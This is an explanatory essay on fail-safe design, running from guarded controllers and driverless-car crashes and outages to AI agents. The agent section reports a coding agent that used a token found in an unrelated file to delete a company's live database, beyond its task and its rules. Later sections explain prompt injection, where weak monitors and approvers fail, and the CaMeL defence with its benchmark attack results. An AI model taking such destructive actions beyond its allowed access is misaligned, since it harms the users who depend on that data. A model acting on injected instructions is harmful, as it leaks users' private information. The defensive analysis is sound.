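| Monitor | Cuts off bad outputs | Simple range checks may miss unsafe outputs |
| Backup | The learned part reports its own failure | Networks are poor at detecting their own errors |
| Monitor with backup (Simplex) | The monitor switches to the backup | Somebody has to specify what the monitor should detect |
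| Value overriding | Replaces uncertain estimates with worst-case ones | A network can be wrong and confident |
| Function modification | Enlarges the box drawn around a detected object | A missed object has no box to enlarge |
| Input partitioning | A conventional program handles inputs on which the network does badly | The conventional program has to be able to do the whole job |

Fenn and colleagues conclude that the traditional designs remain valid in principle but need changes in practice. They think a single channel might be acceptable where safety requirements are minimal. Of the newer proposals, they criticize value overriding most strongly when it reduces safety margins in situations that seem low-risk, which they think violates the principles of fail-safe aircraft design. Input partitioning has been useful for a drone's collision avoidance system, where networks use much less memory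 than the tables they replace, though this doesn't reduce the assurance the networks need.

They cite a paper on Auto GCAS as "compelling evidence" that the Simplex approach works in aviation. But current rules set three requirements for a network guarded by a level A monitor. The network must meet at least level C, the monitor must detect every network failure in all operating conditions, and no network failure may disable the monitor. The kind of isolation Nesti and colleagues used may meet the third requirement, but Fenn and colleagues consider it unclear whether anyone can meet the first two.

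The requirement to detect every failure is easier to meet if the guard checks the physical state instead of the network's reasoning. Auto GCAS doesn't need to determine whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or confused, because these matter only if the aircraft gets too close to the ground. The pendulum's guard likewise doesn't need to determine why the pole is tilting. This works because a few measurable quantities define the hazard. If the hazard is hitting something that only a camera and a network can recognise, the guard may need a network too, and would then be about as hard to certify as the system it guards.

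The level C requirement comes more from regulation than from logic. If the guard and backup keep the system in S whatever the network does, the network's quality affects only how well the system performs and how often the backup takes over. In practice, guards are imperfect, so regulators have good reason to want a network that rarely needs one.

### Guards that share sensors with what they guard

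A guard may fail when the controller does. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the UK's defence research laboratory, list this among the ways an argument for a guard can fail. A common-cause failure such as a GPS fault could make both go wrong, or both could perform poorly in the same situations. The rover has this weakness because its network and its guard both use distances from one LiDAR. If the LiDAR doesn't detect a glass door, the network drives the rover towards the door and the guard doesn't stop it.

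The objection is weaker for Auto GCAS. A disoriented pilot relies on a misleading sense of balance, while the guard relies on GPS and a map, so the guard doesn't share the pilot's error. A GPS error could still send the aircraft towards a hill and also cause the guard to miscalculate where the hill is relative to the aircraft. This is most likely to matter at night or in cloud, when the pilot can't see the hill.

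Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving the guard a different type of sensor and its own computer, or accepting some dependence on the main system and claiming correspondingly lower reliability. Fenn and colleagues describe a dispute over whether the guard should have separate sensors. Jha, Rushby and Shankar argued in 2020 that the main system will always have better perception than its guard, so a guard with separate sensors would detect less than the system it is supposed to correct. They proposed that the guard use the same inputs as the main system to build a model of the surroundings.

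The better choice depends on what the guard has to detect. A cheap distance sensor can detect a wall, but it can't tell a plastic bag from a rock. If the guard only has to detect walls, the sensor's independence is worth more than a sharper picture.

*Certified Control*, a variant of Simplex that Aniculaesei and colleagues summarise, offers a compromise. The main controller has to submit evidence that its proposed action is safe, such as LiDAR readings showing a clear path, and the guard only checks that evidence. Checking evidence is easier than finding it, so the guard can stay simple while the main system does the difficult perception. But if the readings are wrong, the guard will still accept them.

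Separate sensors also don't help when the guard's model of the world is wrong. In the braking example, two independent sensors would both measure the obstacle at 42 metres, and the vehicle would still hit it. The remedy is a pessimistic assumption about braking. But Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a guard can make the wider system unsafe if it intervenes too readily. The ranking of Auto GCAS's requirements reflects the same concern.

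### Measuring the effect of imperfect parts

With a guard in place, the safety argument no longer depends on the complex controller being correct, but it still depends on the guard and backup working. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues think that demanding perfection from every such part is increasingly unrealistic. They propose calculating how much an imperfection affects the whole system.

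Xu and colleagues' main example is a program that sometimes finishes late. The traditional requirement is that it never misses a deadline. They replace this with a weaker one, such as no more than three missed deadlines in a row, or at least eight successes in any ten attempts. They then calculate how far the system could stray from its ideal path under any pattern of misses the weaker requirement allows. If it can't stray far enough to cause harm, the misses are acceptable.

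Suppose the braking vehicle's guard may miss up to three checks in a row, each a tenth of a second apart. At a constant 20 m/s, the vehicle can travel an extra 6 metres before the guard acts, so it needs 48 metres to stop instead of 42, plus the usual allowance for the interval between checks. By adding those 6 metres to the safety margin, the designers can use a cheaper or busier computer. They can also allow for wet ground by adding metres, once somebody has established the worst grip the vehicle will encounter.

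This approach therefore complements a guard more than it competes with one. It adds missed deadlines to F in the formal definition and checks that the system still can't reach an unsafe state. The guarantee holds only while the imperfection stays within the assumed limit, so a fourth missed check would not be covered. Engineers can often justify such limits for a computer's timing or a sensor's accuracy. Justifying one is much harder for a neural network whose input is unlike its training data, so a guard that assumes nothing about the network is the better choice for that part.

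## Driverless cars, for which stopping is not always safe

The guards on the delivery vehicle and the laboratory rover could simply stop the machine, but a car in traffic often cannot stop safely. If it stops in the middle lane of a motorway, a lorry may run into it, and if it stops on a level crossing, a train may hit it. If it blocks the exit of a fire station, it can harm people several streets away by delaying the fire engines.

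Road vehicles therefore have no universal safe state. The industry calls the best available stop a *minimal risk condition*, which is more accurate than "safe state" because some risk may remain. After a failure, the car may have to choose whether to brake where it is, pull over at the next gap or drive on to a quieter road.

The last two require fail-operational design. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car that takes ten seconds to reach the hard shoulder travels up to 300 metres, and it must be able to detect traffic, steer and brake all the way. So it needs a second computer, a second power supply, a spare means of steering and braking, and enough working sensors. Fail-operational design is easier for a car than for an aircraft, which may have to fly for hours after a failure. But as on Ariane 5, a spare computer doesn't help if both computers make the same mistake, such as choosing the wrong manoeuvre.

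### Tempe, Arizona, March 2018

Test cars usually have a human in the driver's seat to take over when the automation fails. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The system reported no sensor or computer failures during the trip.

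| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
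| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software ignored the positions it had recorded under the old one, although it needed them to work out which way she was moving. The software therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each standing still or travelling along with the traffic. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross between junctions, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

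A guard like the F-16's would have needed only the woman's position and speed, not a classification of what she was. The software could have calculated her position and speed if it had kept her earlier positions.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder or more abruptly than set limits. Because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, the software then delayed braking for one second. During that second, it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over, but didn't alert her. It would then brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer do so, so with 0.2 seconds left the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit the pedestrian.

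Steady braking at Uber's limit of 7 m/s² from the start of the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 17 mph, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force. The rule against braking hard when braking could not prevent a collision was therefore probably harmful in itself.

The car had Volvo's own emergency braking, in effect a guard, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the automation was driving. The two companies said this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

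With Volvo's system off, the operator was the only protection against a classification error. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked up about a second before the impact. Police found that a driver could see a person in similar dark clothing from 194 metres. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

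The operator had ridden the same route 73 times with the automation driving. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, so Uber should have expected some operators to stop watching. Boeing made a similar mistake when it counted on pilots to correct MCAS. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to brake hard even when a collision is unavoidable. It also began leaving Volvo's emergency braking on.

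### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, operated cars with nobody in the driver's seat. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of one of them. The Cruise car hit her too, and its left wheel ran over her before it stopped. It then moved off towards the kerb and dragged her about 6 metres. The engineering firm Exponent investigated the accident and found that the car could have stayed where it was, according to Carsifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*.

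The car was carrying out its routine for reaching a safe stop. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) explains that the software had classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was supposed to pull over. Pulling over is sensible after an ordinary sideswipe because it gets the car out of the way of traffic. But the software had also misjudged the car's position and did not recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The woman's feet and lower legs were in one camera's view the whole time, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not track her.

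Pulling over was safe only if the software had correctly judged the type of collision, the car's position and whether anyone was underneath it, and it misjudged all three. With spare brakes or a second computer running the same program, the car would still have pulled over.

Before the impact, the car had tracked the woman correctly. Pedestrians, like trains, don't disappear, so a simple check could have kept the car still after a collision until the software or a person had accounted for everyone who had just been near it. The check would leave some cars blocking a lane after a harmless bump, but that seems acceptable at city speeds.

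Cruise commissioned the published investigation from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm whose clients include both Cruise and General Motors (Smith, 2024). This is a reason to be cautious about the investigation's account of how Cruise dealt with regulators. The technical findings are easier to trust because they are so unfavourable to Cruise.

### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 robotaxis belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The Voice of San Francisco reported almost 1,600 stoppages, so some cars may have stopped more than once. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve the car by hand. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, and one ambulance was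 delayed by 40 minutes.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco outage. But the cars sometimes send a remote worker a confirmation request first, and they sent so many at once that a backlog built up, according to a company statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

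Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 cars share 20 remote workers, and each answer takes a minute. If each car asks a question every two hours, about eight questions arrive per minute, and the workers can answer 20. Now suppose a power cut makes each car ask after every five minutes of driving. The workers can still answer only 20 questions a minute, so each car gets an answer about every 50 minutes and spends roughly 45 of those minutes waiting. Although asking for help makes a single car safer, many cars asking at once can fill the street with stationary vehicles.

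The power cut was a common cause in several ways. It darkened the signals, which produced the questions, and it also disrupted the mobile networks that connect the cars to their remote support, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports. Stalled robotaxis blocked other robotaxis, which Stanford CIS suggests may be hard to untangle if the company treats each car as independent. Even the telephone line for emergency crews was overloaded. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*

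Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to its depots in waves. It then began updating their software to give them more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive. Philip Koopman, who works on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to demand proof that the cars can also handle an earthquake, which could block roads and cut communications at the same time.

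### Official findings from 2026

At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, this time without a power cut. Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). Some passengers were trapped on elevated roads for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Nobody was hurt, but Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars.

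Five months later, service had resumed in parts of the city, but Baidu had still not explained the cause, according to the Chinese outlet FintecDaily (2026). A commentary on the news site ifeng (2026) says the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers and stopped where they were, as their design required. If so, the cars were fail-safe in the same way as a railway signal, but they were on roads where stopping was not safe. The commentary also describes a draft national standard that would require a car to rely on its own systems when communications or remote assistance fail. A car that met this standard could lose its network connection without blocking the road.

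Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for these buses but drove on too early. Waymo explained the fault in a recall notice to the US road safety regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025). The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' intentions, some determined that they were blocking the bus and should move. Waymo corrected the fault in November, and it caused no collisions.

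But the cars kept passing school buses. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB notes that Waymo classes its system as Level 4, which means that the car should manage failures and stop safely without human help, and the car did stop by itself. It then sent a query to remote support about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", which allowed the car to leave, and it drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

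One remedy would be to let remote workers only add caution, so that they could tell a car to stay but never to pass a bus. A wrong answer could then cause a delay but not a dangerous pass. But a car that mistook a parked coach for a school bus might wait behind it indefinitely, so somebody would need a slower, more carefully checked way to release it.

In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether Waymo's fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car.

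Waymo recalled its software twice more in 2026. The first recall concerned floods. On 20 April, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water it could not drive through, and slowed down but kept going (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The second concerned motorway roadworks. Six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp, and seven in the San Francisco area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to Waymo, the software failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

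In both cases, Waymo immediately responded by restricting where and when the cars could drive. This is close to what Kletz recommended for chemical plants. A car that stays off fast roads likely to flood does not have to judge the depth of the water. The protection depends on weather forecasts and maps, which are much easier to check than a driving program, though forecasts can still miss a flash flood.

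### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In most of these cases, the software gave one aim too much weight against another or acted on a wrong assumption, even though nothing had broken. One way to prevent the first kind of mistake is to set rules that the software may never break, whatever its other aims. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driving systems, proposed a set of such rules called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS).

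Its best-known rule sets the smallest safe gap behind another car. Let v be the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes a time ρ to respond, during which it might accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the car in front never brakes harder than B. The safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B,

or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance the car behind covers before it responds. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance that the car in front travels while stopping.

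Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.4 + 46.2 − 25 = 31.6 metres,

or about 1.6 seconds of driving. If the thing in front is a stationary obstacle, the last term disappears and the formula becomes the braking calculation used for the F-16's guard.

The guarantee works as it does in the Simplex architecture. If the car starts with a safe gap and begins its response as soon as the gap shrinks to d, it will not hit the car in front. Other rules cover cutting in, giving way and driving where the view is blocked. If every road user obeyed all the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no collisions. Other road users can still hit a car that is alone in obeying the rules, but that car will never cause a crash under the rules' definition of cause.

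This holds only if

- the sensors detect every relevant road user and measure their positions and speeds correctly
- the car's own brakes achieve at least b on the road it is on
- the car in front never slows faster than B
- people whom the car cannot see move no faster than the designers consider reasonable.

The required gap depends heavily on these numbers, as the table shows.

| Change to the example | Safe gap at 20 m/s |
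|---|---|
| None | 31.6 metres |
| The car in front can brake at 10 m/s² | 36.6 metres |
| The car in front hits something and stops dead | 56.6 metres |
| The car behind can brake at only 3 m/s² | 62.4 metres |
| The car behind takes 1.5 seconds to respond | 68.4 metres |

If the designers assume the car in front will brake at no more than 8 m/s² and it brakes at 10 m/s², the car behind can obey the rule and still hit it at about 25 km/h. Always assuming the worst would require gaps so large that other drivers would keep moving into them. The designers therefore have to decide which behaviour by others is reasonable, and the guarantee covers only that behaviour.

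Perception is the weakest of the four assumptions. In Tempe, a program applying RSS to Uber's classifications would have calculated a safe distance to a vehicle in the next lane. In San Francisco, it might have allowed the car to pull over, because the software had not detected the person underneath. The Mobileye researchers treat perception as a separate problem and propose combining sensing systems that rarely fail together. That requires evidence that the systems fail almost independently, and Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs suggests such evidence is hard to get.

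The rules also settle who caused a crash, which is different from preventing injuries. On 23 January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica and was hit by a Waymo car, suffering minor injuries, according to NHTSA, which opened an investigation. RSS would require a car to slow down where it can't see. If a child might step out 10 metres ahead, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² can stop in time only below about 28 km/h. At 5 metres, the limit is about 18 km/h. The rules could therefore blame the car or clear it for the same crash and the same injuries, depending on which distance the designers chose.

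### Crash statistics and guarantees

Companies usually defend their cars with crash statistics. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, says Apollo Go's safety record is about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). Maxwell reports in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) that Waymo publishes data showing its cars are much less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries.

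Such figures have a big advantage over a proof because they include every crash, even those with causes that nobody listed in advance. They also let a passenger compare a robotaxi with a human driver, which is the choice the passenger faces, and human drivers aren't guaranteed to be safe either. If driverless cars injure fewer people, keeping them off the road until somebody can prove them safe would result in more deaths.

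Deaths are too rare for the comparison to be firm yet. FintecDaily reports that Apollo Go's cars have travelled more than 240 million kilometres without a human driver. Even if no one had died over that distance, the arithmetic used earlier for test hours would support only a claim of less than one death per 80 million kilometres. The rate on American roads is roughly one death per 130 million kilometres. To show a death rate one-tenth of the American rate, the fleet would need to drive about 3.9 billion kilometres without a death. Less serious crashes are far more common, so a company can learn much more about those from the same distance.

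A clean record also describes software that the company may since have replaced. Waymo's cars already had a feature for making way for buses before August 2025, and the trouble began when an update changed a different part of the program. The kilometres driven before the update were therefore poor evidence of how the cars would behave around a school bus after it.

Crash rates also leave out much of the harm that a whole fleet can do at once. The ambulance in San Francisco lost 40 minutes without any collision. The hundred cars that stopped in Wuhan injured nobody, so they hardly affect an injury rate, but the same failure during an evacuation might kill people. A rate averaged over ordinary days gives very little information about that risk.

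An architectural guarantee can cover even a rare event, because the argument for it doesn't depend on how often the event has happened. But the guarantees engineers can give today would not have covered many of the failures described here. Redundant hardware would not have prevented the school bus violations, and RSS would not have helped the Cruise car detect a woman beneath it. Crash statistics are therefore better evidence that an ordinary trip is safer than with a human driver, provided that the company compares similar roads and restarts the count after major software changes.

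Evidence that a thousand cars will not block a city during a disaster has to come from the design and from deliberate tests of it. A company could forecast how its cars would behave without a network, remote workers or traffic lights, then test the forecast by removing all three, first for a few cars on a closed course and later for a larger group on quiet streets at night. The engineers at EBR-II worked up to full power in much the same way, checking their forecasts at every step.

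## AI agents that can delete live data

In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. An agent that manages a company's data should be easier to make fail-safe than a driverless car, because it can nearly always stop safely. The data stays where it is if nobody touches it, whereas a car in traffic may have nowhere safe to stop. But companies often give agents enough access to destroy data with a single wrong command.

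One such company was PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the incident to 24 April 2026, and the company's founder, Jer Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor, a programming tool running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, or virtual disk, that held the live database at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It did this with an API token (a secret key that lets a program send commands to Railway) that it had found in a file unrelated to the task.

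The deletion took nine seconds. Crane says Railway stored the backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too, and the latest copy he could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

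The unsafe action is permanently deleting the last usable copy of live data.

### What the agent was told and what its key allowed

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and writes that nothing warned him it could do more. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says it gave access to everything in the account, the broadest of four access levels. Both can be right, since a token can allow more than its creator intended.

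Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane had a better option. Crane writes that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway's process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Most of the levels he lists limit where a token works, such as one project or one environment, not what it can do there. A token for the live project alone could presumably still have deleted the live database.

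The agent also had written instructions, including one never to run destructive git commands "unless the user explicitly requests them". Git tracks versions of source code, and deleting a volume is not a git command, so the rule did not literally cover the deletion. A sensible reader would apply it to volumes anyway, but the protection depended on the model doing so. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model's explanation of an earlier action is not a log of what caused it.

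Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. This could harm people who weren't using AI. Eleven days earlier, a customer trying to repair a database had used the same API call and deleted the wrong volume, as the customer explains in the forum thread *PostgresSQL Volume lost*. In a related thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee confirmed that the 48-hour window applied only to the website.

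Railway recovered PocketOS's data, according to a message from Crane on 27 April quoted by Tom's Hardware. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps offsite copies in case of disasters, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. He doesn't say which copy Railway used, but it must have been one that the agent had not destroyed with its token. PocketOS had not planned on this recovery, and more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it was possible.

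Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, including deletions of backups. The delay protects against a mistake by an agent, a script or a person if somebody notices within 48 hours. Crane noticed quickly, but the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon. A company that lost a volume at 5 pm on a Friday and discovered this at 9 am on Monday would find out 64 hours later, after the delay had ended.

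Such a delay does not cover two other kinds of deletion. In one case, a Railway customer accidentally erased a group of tables inside a live database but left the volume in place. Railway replied that this case didn't have the same safeguards as PocketOS's, according to docrocket-mad in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The customer needed a separate backup. In the other case, a coding agent deleted 48,000 files after mishandling junctions, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. A junction is a link that makes a folder stored elsewhere appear inside the current one, so clearing one folder can erase files in another. The missing safeguard was presumably a limit on which files the agent could delete, whatever path led to them.

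### Instructions, approval and access

Companies can protect their data from an agent in three ways. They can instruct or train it not to do harm, have somebody approve its actions, or limit its access so that it can't take harmful actions.

Instructions and training cost little and can apply to situations nobody listed. They make mistakes rarer, but they work only when the model interprets the situation correctly, so on their own they provide happy-path safety. Crane reached the same conclusion and wants enforcement built into the hosting company's systems.

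The approver can be another model. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, notes that many agent systems ask a language model whether an action is acceptable and simply follow its answer. The programmer Simon Willison objects that catching 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers look for the other 1% (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Two models may also make the same mistakes, as the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

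A person is less likely to share the model's errors, but people who have to approve requests all day start approving everything, so it helps to ask them less often. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports tests of agents that track where their data came from and request approval only when an action violates a policy. They completed as many tasks as an agent without tracking and needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer approvals, which would reduce 100 requests a day to between 38 and 67. Approval also has to be impossible to skip, and Railway's API did not require any.

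Limiting access follows the principle of *least privilege*, of giving each program only the permissions its task needs. For deletion, this can mean an access key with a narrow scope, a delay before data is erased, or backups that only a separate authority can delete. The table shows which measures would prevent or undo a loss.

| What goes wrong | Instructions | Approval | Narrow key | 48-hour delay | Separate backup |
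|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misjudges what a command will do | Unreliable | If the approver notices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hostile text takes control of the agent | Unreliable | If the approver notices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A key can do more than its owner thinks | Unreliable | If every use needs approval | No | Yes | Yes |
| An authorised person orders the wrong deletion | No | If the approver notices | No | Yes | Yes |
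| A command erases tables but leaves the volume | Unreliable | If the approver notices | If the key excludes it | No | Yes |

The separate backup covers the most failures, but it restores only what existed when somebody last made a copy. An untested backup can also fail without anyone noticing, as the diode did in the Polish hospital's interlock. The delay helps only if the agent's key cannot shorten it. The trusted part therefore consists of the storage system, the people who control the second key, and whoever tests the backups, and safety does not depend on the model being right.

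*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted the harmful command directly, as if the model were already compromised, rather than trying to trick the model into doing harm. Only enforcement outside the model could then stop the command. The paper reports that this protection reduced usefulness in interactive work by 8.6 percentage points.

An agent's access can start narrow and widen during a task. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) proposes withholding risky tools until certain facts are established, such as a confirmed recipient or the user's explicit approval. These facts must come from a trusted source. If the text of an email could mark its own recipient as confirmed, anyone who can send an email could unlock the tool.

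A company can also remove one of an agent's routes to live data. For example, a developer that tests its agents on website tasks can disconnect the test machines from the internet. As long as the isolation holds, an agent under test can't affect a real website, whatever it tries. The tests would be somewhat less realistic, since a simulated website may not behave like the real one.

### How CaMeL keeps data out of the plan

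Restoring a backup can undo a deletion but not a leak. Suppose an assistant can read its user's email and send messages. A stranger could email it instructions to forward private documents. This is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads as part of its work. Taking away the assistant's access to email would prevent the leak but leave it unable to do its job.

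CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, instead limits what the stranger's text can influence. Willison explains it with a user who wants the assistant to look up Bob's address in the latest email and remind him of a meeting the next day:

1. A *privileged* model reads the request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
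2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter passes the email to a *quarantined* model. This model has no tools and can only return a value in the required format, in this case an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted, as does anything calculated from it.
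5. Before each tool runs, a policy checks the labels. If email may go only to trusted recipients, a known address passes and the system can ask the user about an unknown one.

A hostile email can change the address that comes back but can't add a step to the program. Willison's 2023 proposal had the two models but not the labels, and DeepMind's researchers pointed out that an attacker could therefore replace Bob's address and receive whatever the user meant to send Bob. The labels deal with this weakness. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves more generally that changing untrusted data cannot change any value the system treats as trusted.

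The set of failures F therefore includes anything the email might contain and anything the quarantined model might return. The trusted part includes the interpreter, the labels, the policies and the privileged model's understanding of the request. Someone has to write and update those policies, which DeepMind's researchers list among CaMeL's limitations. Untrusted data can still affect which branch of a plan runs. If the plan is to send a reminder when an invoice is overdue, whoever writes the invoice can influence whether the reminder is sent.

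It is less obvious whether CaMeL would have saved PocketOS's data, since nobody had attacked the agent. It probably would have helped, because the agent improvised the deletion after an error, and a plan based on the original task is unlikely to have included it. But if the privileged model had put a deletion in the plan, only a policy about deletions could have stopped it. People also use coding agents largely because the agents can deal with unexpected errors, and a fixed plan makes that much harder.

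### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel, and 35 attacker goals. DeepMind's researchers wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a separate run of CaMeL's released code, adapted to fit the benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a competing system, completed 59 but didn't stop every attack. By the arithmetic used earlier for test hours, 629 attacks without a success support only the claim that fewer than about one in 210 would succeed, so the case for CaMeL rests mainly on its design.

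In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write the plan before seeing any results, so it needs to know exactly what form each tool's output will take. The researchers had to add this information to the tool descriptions. Stronger models seem to plan better under these conditions, so the drop in completion rate may keep shrinking as models improve.

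The benefit also varied between models. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on a version of AgentDojo that the researchers adapted for several agents.

| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

The benchmark's attacks already fail against GPT-5.5, so a company using that model might reasonably ask why it should adopt CaMeL and complete fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues reply that these attacks don't adapt to the model, and that adaptive attackers in a large study broke through every leading model tested. This is a good argument for using CaMeL with an assistant that reads email from strangers, but a much weaker one for an agent that sees only its own company's files.

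The few attacks that still succeeded with CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents, where untrusted data could lose its label even though each agent was secure individually. When the researchers made the labels carry over from one agent to the next, no attack succeeded, but the completion rate on the professional tasks fell by another 3.2 points on average.

### Proofs about the software around the model

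Several papers from 2026 prove properties of the software that surrounds a model. Like the Simplex architecture, they treat the model as untrusted.

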